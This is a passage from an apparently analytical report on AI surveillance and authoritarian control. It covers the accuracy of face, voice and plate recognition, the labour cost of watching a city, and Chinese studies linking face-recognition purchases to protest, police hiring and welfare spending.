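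The false alert rate also rises with the length of the watchlist, because each extra photograph is another chance of a false match. If a stranger matches any given photograph with probability f, and the list holds N photographs, the chance of a false alert is 1 − (1 − f)^N, or about Nf when Nf is small. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives a false alert rate of 1 in 5,700 for a list of 18,000 photographs, which implies that f is about one in 100 million. The software therefore rarely confuses two strangers, but if a ruler put 1.8 million people on the list, about one in 57 passers-by who were not on it would trigger a false alert at the same setting.

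### Good photographs and busy streets

Face recognition has little room left to improve on good photographs. According to Policing Insight, the top 16 algorithms in NIST's ranking each miss fewer than 1% of people when testers hold false positives at 0.3%. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% with false positives at 0.1%. Klare (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, found that accuracy in matching pairs of police mugshots had hardly changed in three years. Klare, who works for the face recognition company ROC, suggests that some of the remaining errors may come from identical twins or mistakes in the records. Over the same three years, error rates for faces turned more than 45 degrees from the camera fell by more than two-thirds.

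Video is harder, because people look away, move and stand far from the camera. Hom and colleagues compared the best algorithm of 2015 with the best of 2024 on the same footage.

| Footage | Size of watchlist | Missed, best of 2015 | Missed, best of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-boarding gate | 48,000 | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 45% | 0% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 24% | 3% |
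| Concourse | 48,000 | 35% | 5% |
| Television journalism | 935 | 62% | 20% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, since each test allowed a different number of false alerts, such as ten in the 48 hours of concourse footage. Some tests also used only 50 to 80 actors. Still, the share of people that software missed in a concourse fell from one in three to one in twenty over nine years. In separate trials with long lenses and cooperative subjects, recognition worked at 300 metres even in turbulent air, but was much less accurate at 650 metres and beyond.

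Tests on real streets give lower figures. The National Physical Laboratory ran Corsight's software on video from five London police deployments in 2022, in which 401 volunteers walked repeatedly through the crowd. The software recognised them 89% of the time, ranging from 84% on a day in Oxford Street to 93% on a day at Piccadilly Circus. The weather was sunny, and the volunteers had been told not to look down at their phones. In a University of Cambridge field test, the system that Essex Police use found only about half of the people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

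Even with a 50% miss rate, the system could be useful for controlling a population, because most people pass many cameras. If each camera had an independent one-in-two chance of recognising someone, a person who walked past ten of them would escape notice about once in a thousand times. The misses would not be independent, though, because a hat or mask that defeats one camera will probably defeat the next.

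The fullest record of routine live facial recognition is the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), which logs every deployment in London. From 6 January to 16 October, the cameras scanned about 4.6 million faces against watchlists of around 18,000 people, leading to about 2,900 alerts and 1,500 arrests. Seventeen alerts were false, or one for every 270,000 faces. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports a similar rate for September 2024 to September 2025, with 10 false alerts from more than three million faces. None of these led to an arrest, but eight of the ten people were black. The log cannot show how many wanted people the cameras failed to recognise.

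In an average deployment of about five hours, some 16,000 people passed the cameras and officers had ten alerts to check. No number of officers could have compared 16,000 faces with 18,000 photographs from memory. But the method depends on wanted people passing the cameras. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at busy London railway stations and got one false alert and no correct ones.

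### Voices, number plates and searchable video

The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing or added words as a share of the words spoken. Microsoft researchers reported in 2016 that their software had matched professional transcribers on recorded telephone calls. Both got about 6% of the words wrong in calls between strangers and about 11% in calls between friends or relatives. Since then, speech recognition has improved mainly in handling noise, accents and more languages, though it still does worse in languages with few recordings to train on. An 11% error rate is too high for a court transcript but hardly matters when searching a million calls for talk of a strike.

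Speaker identification works much like face recognition, but it uses a template made from a voice and is far less precise. Good systems in NIST's evaluations have typically had error rates of a few per cent on telephone recordings. If a stranger matched any one voice 2% of the time, a list of 1,000 voices would produce about 20 false matches for every caller. The technique is therefore better for checking whether a suspect is on a particular line than for finding him among all callers, and the phone number usually identifies the caller anyway.

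Plate readers have the easiest task, because number plates are designed to be read and drivers have to display them. By the late 2010s, Britain's national network was taking in about 50 million readings a day, so even at 97% accuracy it would have misread 1.5 million of them. Most misreadings do no harm, because they don't match a vehicle that the police want.

Searching video from a written description is newer. Developers train a model on captioned pictures until an image and a sentence that describes it produce similar templates. An officer without a name, photograph or watchlist can then type "man in a red jacket carrying a folded banner", and the software ranks stored frames by how well they fit. Accuracy is hard to summarise in one figure because it depends on the description, and the officer has to look at the results. Watford (2026), in *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight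 Lag Behind*, reports that American police increasingly use AI to sort body-camera footage, jail calls and social media records, and that experts say it can analyse hours of footage in minutes. Months after a demonstration, a government can search footage that nobody would have had time to watch.

### What it costs to listen to a city

A rough calculation for a hypothetical city shows how much labour machine surveillance saves. If a million residents each spend ten minutes a day on the phone to one another, their calls total five million minutes a day, or about 83,000 hours, since each call has two people on it. The city's 10,000 cameras record another 240,000 hours a day.

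If workers cost $20 an hour, a transcriber who needs four hours for each hour of speech would cost $80 per hour of speech, and a guard who can watch four screens at once would cost $5 per screen per hour. OpenAI has offered machine transcription since 2023 at $0.006 a minute, or $0.36 per hour of speech, and in 2025 it added a smaller model at half that price. If a day's transcripts came to roughly 750 million words, a small language model could read them for about $100 at 2025 prices, and a stronger one for about $3,000.

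The price of searching video varies much more. Amazon has charged about ten cents a minute to search stored video for faces, which comes to $1.4 million a day for this city. If the police ran their own software, and a $1-an-hour processor could handle 30 cameras, they would pay about $8,000 a day.

| Daily task | Hours of human work | Cost by hand | Cost by machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing 83,000 hours of calls | 333,000 | $6.7 million | $30,000 |
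| Reading the transcripts | 50,000 | $1 million | $100 to $3,000 |
| Watching 240,000 hours of footage | 60,000 | $1.2 million | $8,000 to $1.4 million |

Doing these tasks by hand would take about 55,000 people every day, more than three times as many watchers per resident as the Stasi had. The software would therefore mostly do work that no secret police had ever managed to do, so comparing it with the informers it might replace understates the change. Transcribing and reading every call for a year would cost only about $11 million, or $11 per resident.

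Someone still has to check the calls that the software flags. If calls last three minutes on average, the city makes about 1.7 million of them a day. If the software flagged 1%, people would have to check about 17,000 calls. At ten minutes each, that would take about 2,800 hours, a day's work for about 350 people. Checking therefore accounts for nearly all the remaining labour, and the amount depends on how often the software flags innocent people.

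### Ten targets in a million

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* argues that false alarms will always limit what surveillance systems can do for a ruler. If ten people in a population of one million are plotting something the government wants to stop, a system that is right 99% of the time about both plotters and everyone else will flag nearly all ten. It will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in a thousand of those flagged is a real target. Checking everyone flagged for ten minutes each would take about 1,700 hours.

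A second test of equal accuracy would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first test's. It would clear 99% of the innocent people the first had flagged, leaving about 100, and would still catch 98% of the targets. But errors are seldom independent. A journalist who sets off one alarm by telephoning dissidents will probably set off another by meeting them. If the second test also flagged 30% of these innocent people, 3,000 would remain.

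Anastasopoulos and Lian call the choice of threshold "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". If the threshold is low, the state harasses many innocent people and makes enemies, but if it is high, the state misses real opponents. They do not expect better technology to remove the dilemma, for three reasons. Dissidents will remain rare. People learn to avoid whatever the system looks for, for example by using code words or leaving their phones at home. And local officials and equipment suppliers distort the data to please their superiors or customers.

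They expect rulers to swing between the two errors, tightening control until people protest and then abruptly loosening it. Their main example is China's zero-covid policy, under which a coloured code on a person's phone determined whether he could travel or enter public places. After protests in November 2022, Beijing lifted most restrictions within weeks, while the police pursued some protesters. The example is only partly convincing, because the codes were meant to stop an infection rather than predict dissent, and economic damage from the policy also led the government to give way.

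The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the assumed 1% false alert rate. Face recognition in London gives a false alert for about one in 270,000 people, which would mean about four false alerts in a million people instead of 10,000. However, London's police are looking for people they already know about. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can identify known people, but argue that picking unknown opponents out of a whole population is a different kind of task.

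However, governments seldom start from a whole population. Old arrest records, membership lists and the phone contacts of known activists might narrow the search to 10,000 people who include all ten targets. The same 99% accurate system would then flag about 100 innocent people. Prior suspicion acts as a second test, and secret police have always had plenty of it. The dilemma matters more when a government is looking for opponents nobody suspects, such as a quiet official or a student who has never been to a meeting.

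Checking the false alarms would also take little labour. At ten minutes each, 10,000 of them would take about 1,700 hours, or about a year's work for one person. Even if the system produced that many new ones every day, about 210 people could check them, while the Stasi had 17,000 people for the same population. False alarms would become a serious burden only if the police arrested everyone on the list instead of checking each person.

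Some rulers would accept many wrongful arrests. Stalin's police arrested people to fill quotas in 1937 and 1938, and most of their victims were innocent, yet he stayed in power until his death. Mistakes may also fall on people whose anger worries the government less. Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, reports that in tests of the facial recognition software British police use to search their national database, the false positive rate was 5.5% for black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. The Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* says that manual checks reduce the risk of investigating the wrong person, and that the department has bought replacement software that shows no significant differences between groups at suitable settings. A ruler who depends on one ethnic group and distrusts another might not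 require such checks or replace the software.

An inaccurate system can also frighten people into obedience. Anastasopoulos and Lian acknowledge that people who believe a system sees everything will censor themselves even when nobody is watching, which they call a "panopticon bluff". They think the bluff will fail once people see the system make mistakes. That could happen, but people who see an innocent neighbour arrested may instead decide to be more careful. In the example with ten targets, an opponent has a 99% chance of trouble and an innocent person a 1% chance. Although nearly everyone the system flags is innocent, staying out of politics still cuts a person's risk by a factor of 99. The bluff would stop working if the system punished people almost at random, because obeying would then make them no safer.

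A frightened population leaves the ruler badly informed, much as in Wintrobe's dictator's dilemma. So the calibration problem limits how well a ruler can find hidden opponents and judge the public mood, but it does much less to restore his need for a large workforce.

### Police drones and their pilots

Machines have done less to replace people who use force. The police drones now spreading through American cities mostly carry cameras, and they save time for patrol officers and pilots rather than riot police.

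Drone pilots in the United States must ordinarily keep their aircraft in sight, so a police department that wants to fly one across a city from a desk needs a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airspace. The agency granted 976 waivers for "drone as first responder" programmes between 2018, when the first such programme began, and April 2025, when it made the process faster. Lipton (2026), in *Hundreds Of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across The Country*, reports that the agency issued more waivers in the next ten months than in the previous seven years. By February 2026, more than 1,000 police, fire and other emergency agencies had received one under the new process, though some had yet to launch a programme.

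Police drones are kept in docks around the city, often on the roofs of municipal buildings, and increasingly fly themselves to emergency calls. According to Ludwig (2026), in *First Came the Flock Cameras. Now Local Cops Want Autonomous Drones*, they can follow a single vehicle across an entire city and, with little extra software, read number plates. Many of the calls they respond to are minor and concern loud music, homeless people or someone's mental health.

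Lipton notes that automation lets one operator fly several police drones at once, but gives no number. Some figures are available from the war in Ukraine. Ukraine used 117 drones to attack Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025, and President Zelensky said that each had its own operator. Later that year, a Ukrainian officer said that software from the company Swarmer, which lets a group of drones coordinate an attack among themselves, allowed a crew of three to do work that would otherwise have taken nine. That reduces the crew by two-thirds, but is still far from one person directing fifty drones.

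### What the war in Ukraine shows about autonomy

Drone makers in Ukraine turned to autonomy largely because of jamming. A small attack drone often loses its radio link in the last few hundred metres, as it drops towards its target, so both sides have fitted some drones with software that keeps them on target after the signal is lost. Usually a pilot still finds and chooses the target and marks it on a screen, and the software flies the last few seconds. Many units have avoided jamming altogether by steering drones through a long fibre-optic cable.

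A pilot who marks the target can still refuse to do so. Most of the drones in the war, like the ground robots at Lyptsi, therefore depend on people who can refuse, though those people now work away from the front.

A government facing its own citizens would seldom have to deal with military jammers, so its police could keep their radio links and would have less need for autonomous targeting. One pilot might also be able to supervise more machines than a soldier can under fire. But picking out the organiser of a march from the people around him would be much harder for software than following a tank across a field. For a ruler who did not care whom he hit, current technology may already be good enough, and he would need only a few willing pilots.

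### Arrest, detention and repair

London's police say in *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* that trained officers review every face recognition alert before anyone acts on it, and officers made the 1,500 arrests recorded in the log for 2026. In Croydon, in south London, the force tried cameras fixed in the street instead of the usual van. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* describes how staff could turn these on and monitor them remotely, but officers still had to be nearby to make stops and arrests. There is some evidence from China that police forces hire fewer people after they buy face recognition, so the technology can reduce the number of staff needed for watching even where arrests take as many officers as before.

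Better identification can increase the demand for enforcers, because each correct alert gives officers another person to stop. Prisons also need a lot of labour, with roughly one officer for every four prisoners in England and Wales. At that ratio, locking up 1% of a city of a million people would take 2,500 officers, twelve times as many as are needed to check 10,000 false alarms a day.

Machines also need people to maintain them. Around 2011 the US Air Force estimated that keeping one Reaper, a large armed drone, in the air around the clock took about 180 people, including mechanics and the analysts who studied its video. Small police drones that recharge in their own docks need far less attention, and software now does some of the analysts' work. But drones that fly every day still break down, and the people who repair them could refuse to, like the technicians in the crackdown example.

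Cameras have been of limited use to governments once large crowds were on the street. Iran installed street cameras to detect women who broke its dress code, but Anastasopoulos and Lian report that the cameras neither ended the defiance nor prevented the huge protests of January 2026. The government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, which still required large numbers of men willing to shoot, and it may have killed more than 30,000 people.

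Software can coerce people with less human labour by denying them access to things. During a 2022 banking scandal in the Chinese province of Henan, local officials reportedly turned angry depositors' health codes red, which kept them from travelling to a protest without anyone having to arrest or detain them. This worked because guards and clerks across the province were already turning away anyone with a red code, a task that automatic gates could also do.

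## Statistical and survey studies of surveillance in China

A camera network that works as designed may still do little for the government that installed it. Testing this requires comparing places that have such systems with places that do not. Most of this research concerns China, where comparison is possible because local governments installed surveillance systems at different times and the finance ministry keeps a database of public purchase contracts.

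### Unrest and face-recognition contracts

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether Chinese officials buy face recognition in response to unrest, and whether unrest then becomes less likely. They compared 344 prefectures, most of which are cities with their surrounding countryside.

To measure purchases, they matched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with a list of 7,837 Chinese face-recognition firms. This left 28,023 contracts with the police and other public security bodies. In one of these, from August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people. To measure unrest, they used GDELT, a project whose software extracts events from news reports around the world. They sorted its 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020 into protests, demands (for aid or a change of leader, for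 instance) and threats (of a boycott, for instance).

When a prefecture had about 18 more unrest events in a quarter (one standard deviation), its police signed about 0.7 more contracts for face recognition in the next quarter (about 0.2 standard deviations). The average prefecture had only 2.4 events and 1.7 contracts a quarter, so this is a modest response to an unusually bad three months. Purchases hardly rose before the unrest, which suggests that officials were reacting to it.

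A booming city might have both more protests and a richer police force, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather to isolate the effect of unrest. Weather does not depend on police budgets, so if purchases also follow unrest that the weather helped to bring about, the unrest is probably the cause. They took 18 weather measures from 260 stations and used an algorithm to select the combinations that best predicted unrest. Weather mattered mostly on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China, and the first predictor selected was thunder on such a day. Bad weather may contribute to unrest by causing hardship that people blame on officials, or by making it harder for the police to turn out.

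With this method the effect on purchases was larger, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations. However, the algorithm divides the data at random, and the division used for these figures happened to give a high result. Across 100 different divisions, the middle estimate was 0.24, close to the result of the simple comparison.

### Did unrest fall?

Restless places buy more face recognition, so a direct comparison would make the technology look useless or even harmful. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether the same kind of weather leads to less unrest where the police already own more of it. In simplified form, they estimated

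Unrest = a × (stock of face recognition) + b × (conducive weather) + c × (weather × stock)

with further terms for each prefecture, each quarter and local conditions such as income. If face recognition helps the police to contain unrest, c should be negative. In their first version b was 0.92 and c was −0.23, so a stock one standard deviation larger cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter. If a spell of conducive weather would otherwise have brought ten extra events, it brought seven or eight.

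They ran the same test on other purchases. The ranges below cover four versions of each estimate, with different controls.

| What the local government had bought | Cut in the effect of conducive weather |
|---|---|
| Face recognition for the police | 25% to 29% |
| Face recognition and cameras together | 62% to 70% |
| Cameras alone | None measurable |
| Face recognition for hospitals, schools and banks | About 5%, too small to distinguish from zero |

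Beraja and colleagues describe the joint effect of cameras and software as a halving, although their coefficients imply a somewhat larger cut. If well-run cities simply had more modern technology and less unrest, face recognition in hospitals would appear to work too, but the last row shows that it does not. Past unrest and the career ambitions of local leaders did not explain the result either.

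The evidence is good but not overwhelming. Only two of the four estimates for face recognition alone are statistically significant. The effect is clearest for protests, which fall by about a third, and there is no clear effect on demands. The combined measure multiplies a prefecture's stock of software by its stock of cameras, so a high value may partly reflect heavy spending on security of every kind.

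The study also measures how strongly unrest responds to a trigger, not how much unrest there is. In average weather, a larger stock of face recognition technology made almost no difference to unrest. The estimates do not show how many protests the technology prevented in a year. Beraja and colleagues say that China's stability is not mainly due to AI.

Censorship is a further difficulty. If the police forces that buy face recognition also become better at keeping protests out of the news, reported unrest will fall even if real unrest does not. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, and that their counts closely match those from Radio Free Asia, which the Chinese government does not control. These points reduce the problem but do not remove it, because both sources can miss a small protest that nobody writes about.

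### Six fewer recruits

The same study contains the most direct evidence on whether machines replace enforcers. A year after a prefecture bought more face recognition, its police force hired fewer people. In the online appendix, the fall is 0.07 standard deviations for each standard deviation of extra contracts, or about six recruits, compared with an average of 59 a year per prefecture. The share of desk jobs among new posts also rose by 4 to 5 percentage points. Beraja and colleagues suggest that the software does some of the work of patrol officers but requires other officers to analyse what it finds.

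This supports step 4 of the argument only weakly. China has about two million police officers, or nearly 6,000 for each prefecture, so six fewer recruits amount to about 0.1% of a prefecture's force. The estimate for hiring is not statistically significant at the usual level, though the one for desk jobs is. The figures come from a company that lists public-sector vacancies and probably omit many of the auxiliaries whom Chinese police forces hire on contract. This analysis also did not use the weather method, so something else could have led the same forces to buy software and slow their hiring.

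Officers' move to desk work may matter more than the fall in their numbers. Officers who check matches on a screen leave a record of what they did, so they have fewer chances than patrolmen to ignore an offence. They also have less reason to, because they never face a crowd. The same is true of the remote operators of riot-control robots.

### The Golden Shield

A ruler who needs less cooperation will probably offer less in return for it. The best test of this comes from an older system, the Golden Shield. The Chinese government approved this national project in 2001 to give the police digital surveillance. Its first phase, which some places completed by 2005, linked population databases to identity-card scanners in hotels, internet cafés, stations and airports. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted his local police, who sent officers to stop him. The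 second phase added street cameras. Under the 3111 Initiative, about 660 pilot counties and city districts completed their camera systems in three waves, in 2008, 2010 and 2012.

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2021) begins with a version of the dictator's dilemma. A ruler who cannot identify his radical opponents spends money on welfare and public services that benefit everyone. This keeps protests small because it satisfies moderates, even though it does not win over the radicals. Once surveillance identifies the radicals, he can arrest them and spend less on everybody else.

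To test this, Xu compared changes in counties that had completed a system with changes over the same years in counties that had not. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of any fixed difference between the two groups, such as one being richer throughout. It assumes that without the new system both groups would have changed by the same amount.

After the first phase, counties with completed systems spent an estimated 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts than they would have without them. A second method, which allows for the possibility that past spending influenced which counties got the system first, gave 3.6%, and a third gave 6.9%. Xu treats the first two estimates as upper and lower bounds.

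To measure arrests, Xu used a US government commission's database of Chinese political prisoners, with 4,531 usable cases from 2006 to 2017. Pilot counties detained about 0.1 more activists a year than other counties, an increase equal to roughly three-quarters of the 0.13 average. The result held when Xu excluded Tibet, Xinjiang and Beijing, where repression is heaviest, though one of the two methods then gave an increase of only 0.04.

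An increase of 0.1 per county comes to about 60 more recorded detentions a year across all the pilot counties. The true number is surely higher, since many detentions never reach a foreign database. Even a few dozen arrests could matter a great deal if they remove the people who would have organised everyone else. Preventive repression works this way in Dragu and Lupu's model.

The largest group of pilot counties finished their systems in 2012, the year Xi Jinping became party leader, and a national crackdown on lawyers and activists followed. If pilot counties had more lawyers and activists to arrest, detentions would have risen faster there even without new cameras. The two groups had nearly identical arrest trends before 2012, which is reassuring but does not rule out this explanation, because a crackdown that began that year would not have affected the earlier trend.

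### More spending, with less work per arrest

The Golden Shield led to more spending on repression, even though the technology saves labour. The system's own cost does not explain the increase, because the central government paid for most of the system and Xu's figures for local security spending exclude that cost.

Software can reduce the work each case takes and still increase the total, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose informers and analysts need 1,000 hours to find one organiser, and arresting, questioning and trying him takes another 200. Ten cases a year take 12,000 hours. If software cuts the search to 50 hours, each case takes 250 hours, almost four-fifths less than before. But the police can now find many more people, and if they pursue 60 a year, the total rises by a quarter to 15,000 hours.

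This is compatible with the slower hiring that Beraja and colleagues found. Their data cover later years and a technology that replaces patrols more directly. A police force can also spend more on salaries, equipment and detention while recruiting fewer people. In both cases the ruler still depends on enforcers, and the Golden Shield gave them more to do. Total spending on repression is therefore a poor guide to step 4, because a rising budget could mean either that machines have replaced nobody or that they have made each arrest so cheap that the government wants more of them.

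### Less for everyone else

Xu's results on public services bear most directly on step 5. In counties with a completed first-phase system, annual welfare spending was about 31 million yuan lower than it would otherwise have been, and agricultural spending about 10 million yuan lower. Security spending was 29 million yuan higher, and education spending showed no clear change. Welfare budgets still grew in these counties, but more slowly than in others.

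Arrests show that a government has become better at punishing people, while welfare spending is closer to a measure of what it pays them to acquiesce. If welfare spending grows more slowly once the police can identify opponents, people have probably lost some bargaining power, even though they still pay taxes and outnumber the police. Such a slowdown is the closest that statistical evidence comes to showing that surveillance makes a government bargain less.

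Xu argues that county governments did not cut pensions and other welfare merely to pay for police, because the cuts were about 60% larger than the increase in security spending. Officials may have spent the rest on development projects, which help their careers. Xu also considers it unlikely that better information let them deliver the same welfare for less money, because the police built the system to watch people and it had nothing to do with delivering services.

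The results for the camera phase are less persuasive. Pilot counties had 2.4% fewer hospital beds than expected, but there was no clear effect on welfare centres or the number of children in school. The largest differences were in farming, where grain output was 4.7% lower and oil-crop output 10.8% lower. Xu uses harvests as a stand-in for government support to farmers, but a county that built over its fields would also harvest less grain.

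The spending figures also have weaknesses. They cover only two years after the first phase, 2006 and 2007. The roughly 40 prefectures that finished early had won awards from the Ministry of Public Security for their work, so their police forces may have been unusually capable or favoured. Estimates in yuan give most weight to the counties with the biggest budgets.

Xu's result shows how county leaders behave when arrests become easier, but a county leader's position differs from a national ruler's. His residents cannot overthrow him, but his superiors can end his career if there is disorder, so he has a reason to prevent it as cheaply as he can. A national government might respond in the same way, but it also has to consider the loyalty of county leaders, and it might maintain welfare for reasons of ideology or prestige.

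The technology studied was primitive by current standards. The first phase consisted largely of databases and card scanners, and the later data on face recognition end before language models could read a city's messages. Newer systems should find hidden opponents more easily. They may also find so many mildly discontented people that arresting them all would be impractical, and a government might then go back to buying them off.

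### Cameras on the street and names on a list

In the weather study, cameras alone made no measurable difference. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper presented at a conference in August 2026, helps to explain why. It distinguishes two ways surveillance might reduce protest. People who can see a camera may restrain themselves, and software that identifies people may let police reach organisers before a protest grows.

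One study used image-recognition software to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view pictures from 577,637 places in China, then linked the cameras to the locations of 136,330 protests and to records of which cities had bought face recognition. Dense clusters of cameras were associated with fewer protests within 200 metres. Some protests appeared to move to places 200 to 400 metres away, and beyond that the cameras had no effect. Cities with more face recognition had fewer protests overall, especially where cameras were also dense, but cities with more cameras did not reliably have fewer.

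The larger number of protests suggests that the earlier data are incomplete. GDELT yielded 9,267 events of all kinds over seven years, so it probably missed most Chinese protests. The two studies agree about cameras even though they use different records of unrest. The 2026 paper's result for face recognition is an association, and cities that bought the technology may also have strengthened their police in other ways.

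Visible cameras do little for a ruler beyond protecting particular squares and buildings, because a protest can move two streets away. Identifying the organisers appears to help a ruler more. This still requires enforcers, but only one or two need to go to an organiser's front door, and few policemen would find that as hard as firing on a crowd.

People may also get used to being watched. In *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) studied two pilot surveillance projects that happened to coincide with two national social surveys, and also used interviews and field observation. Compliance with the authorities rose significantly when surveillance was new, but the effect later faded, and stronger surveillance did not restore it. Chen and Zhan think that people at first regulate their own behaviour and monitor one another, then become accustomed to the system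 and revise their estimate of the risk.

This fits the prediction of Anastasopoulos and Lian that a "panopticon bluff" will fail once people have seen how a system works in practice. However, the study concerns everyday compliance. People who learn that a camera will not get them fined for a minor offence may still believe, correctly, that organising a strike would bring the police. In Xu's data the extra arrests continued for at least four years, and the gap between pilot and other counties closed only in 2017. Xu could not tell whether the police had by then arrested most dissidents or the remaining ones had learned to hide.

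### Watched by students or by software

The Stasi spent heavily on informers and also lost goodwill by using them, because people resent a state that turns their friends into spies. In *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, Xu tested whether surveillance by software provokes the same resentment. In March 2019 Xu recruited 539 students at two Chinese universities and gave them paper questionnaires, since people might censor themselves in an online survey about online surveillance.

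The students read about a university that moves residents from a new dormitory to a bad old one and refuses to refund the difference. The residents consider complaining to the Ministry of Education, and those who join in risk interrogation and a mark on their record. Some students then read that the university used student informers, others that it monitored people digitally, and others that it did not know who was taking part. The main results come from 353 students who answered the same questions before and after reading this.

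| Outcome | Student informers | Digital monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in fellow residents | Down 23% | Down 10% |
| Approval of the university authorities | Down 26% | No clear change |
| Share of other students expected to join (average 44%) | Down 18 points | Down 16 points |
| Own willingness to complain online | No clear change | Down 12% |

Digital monitoring discouraged the protest at least as well as informers did, and did much less damage to trust and to the authorities' standing. Most of the effect seems to have come from the students' expectations about one another. Those who knew of the surveillance expected fewer others to join and so became less willing to join themselves, while changes in trust explained almost none of the effect. As in Hume's point about presumed opinion, the students obeyed partly because they thought everyone else would.

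If the same holds outside universities, a ruler who replaces informers with software saves their wages, silences people about as well, and is disliked less. But the informer version mentioned betrayal and personal gain, so some students may have been reacting more to the treachery than to being watched by a person. A quarrel over dormitories is also much less dangerous than opposition to the Communist Party. Xu argues that surveillance which deters a mild protest should deter a risky one even more. That is plausible for most people, though those who join a dangerous movement have usually already accepted the risk of punishment.

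Xu also looked for the effect outside the experiment. A national survey of nearly 11,000 people was under way when explosions at the port of Tianjin killed 173 people on 12 August 2015, and online surveillance and censorship increased about tenfold. Respondents interviewed just after the explosions were less confident that they could speak freely or petition the government than those interviewed just before, but they trusted other people as much. They also had a lower opinion of the government, which Xu attributes to the accident itself. The accident might also have reduced their confidence in petitioning, so this test adds only a little to the experiment.

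### Telling people what surveillance is for

Many Chinese people approve of surveillance cameras, and state encouragement is only part of the reason. The University of Oxford's *Surveillance cameras boost locals' sense of safety* reports that researchers combined more than 22,000 camera contracts with household surveys and found that higher spending on cameras made local residents feel safer. Migrants felt safer only if they had strong ties to people around them.

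Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, tested how far this approval depends on what people believe surveillance is for. In March and April 2023 they ran two online experiments with 2,133 people in total. Everyone read that surveillance helps to catch criminals and control epidemics. Some also read that the state uses it to collect data on citizens' daily lives, some that it is used to suppress dissent, and some read both. Everyone then rated four measures from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support).

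| Measure | Average support | Change after reading about both purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras in public places | 3.35 | −0.12 |
| Cameras in residential compounds | 3.30 | −0.14 |
| Tracking phones' locations | 2.7 | −0.27 |
| Analysing messages, searches and purchases | 2.2 | −0.22 |

Reading about repression lowered support more than reading about data collection. But support depended far more on the type of surveillance than on what people had read. People who had just learned that the police use cameras against protesting property owners still supported cameras, while analysis of their phones was unpopular even with those who had read only about its benefits. Party members were slightly less supportive of public cameras than non-members with similar trust in the government, perhaps because some of them expect the cameras to be used to monitor officials too.

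Guo and Kostka (2025), in *Knowing Is Disturbing*, ran a larger experiment with 4,507 people in the summer of 2023 and conducted 50 interviews in ten Chinese cities. Respondents in the experiment read about the daily life of a fictional character, Xiao Zhang. In some versions the state watched him through his own devices, in others it watched everybody in public places, and some versions included censorship. Respondents said how they would feel in his position.

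Learning about state control mainly reduced good feelings such as happiness and security, and that loss accounted for much of the fall in support. It made people only slightly more angry or afraid. Surveillance had a stronger effect than censorship, and the effect was greatest when Xiao Zhang was personally the target. Well-educated people between their late twenties and mid-thirties reacted most strongly, as did those who followed foreign news or had spent time abroad.

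Support fell much further when Guo and Kostka asked about Xiao Zhang's situation than when they asked about the Chinese government's real policies. Respondents may have hidden their real opinion of the government, or they may have talked themselves into accepting something they cannot change. The difference matters to a ruler because people who hide their anger may act on it once they see others doing so, whereas those who have talked themselves into acceptance probably won't act.

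Both experiments measured people's opinions a few minutes after they had read a short text, but not their later behaviour. Both samples also contained too many young or well-educated internet users to represent China's population. The results show that approval depends partly on ignorance, but a citizen who dislikes phone tracking still acquiesces to it if he carries his phone.

Surveillance, however, deters people only if they know about it, and these experiments suggest that they like it less once they understand its purpose. Xu suggests that a government can get round this problem by publicising a few arrests as a warning and concealing the rest.

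### Other countries and governments in trouble

Almost all this evidence comes from one country, China, which has a large and disciplined police force, detailed population records and a domestic surveillance industry. Police demand helped to build that industry. In the two years after a firm won its first contract from the police in a prefecture with recent unrest, it produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%. Such contracts also roughly tripled a firm's chance of starting to export.

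*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) finds that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI, and more likely to buy it from China, especially after unrest at home. These purchases coincide with a broader decline in the quality of the importing country's institutions. This correlation does not show that the software causes the decline, since a government that is already dismantling its courts has good reason to buy surveillance technology. Nor does it show that the systems work as well as they do in China when the importing country's police keep poor records and have too few trained analysts.

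No study has yet tested the technology in a government that was close to falling. The protests in these data were local, and if a county police force had failed, the province or Beijing could have sent another. The studies therefore provide considerable evidence about how surveillance affects the number of small protests that might grow, but none about what happens once a protest has grown and the police are deciding whether to obey.

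## Reports on surveillance systems in use

Journalists, human rights researchers and courts have described several governments that were locking up a large part of a population or facing a crowd they could not easily disperse. The statistical studies do not cover such governments. The reports are less systematic, but they often show who did the work and who might have refused to do it.

### Xinjiang

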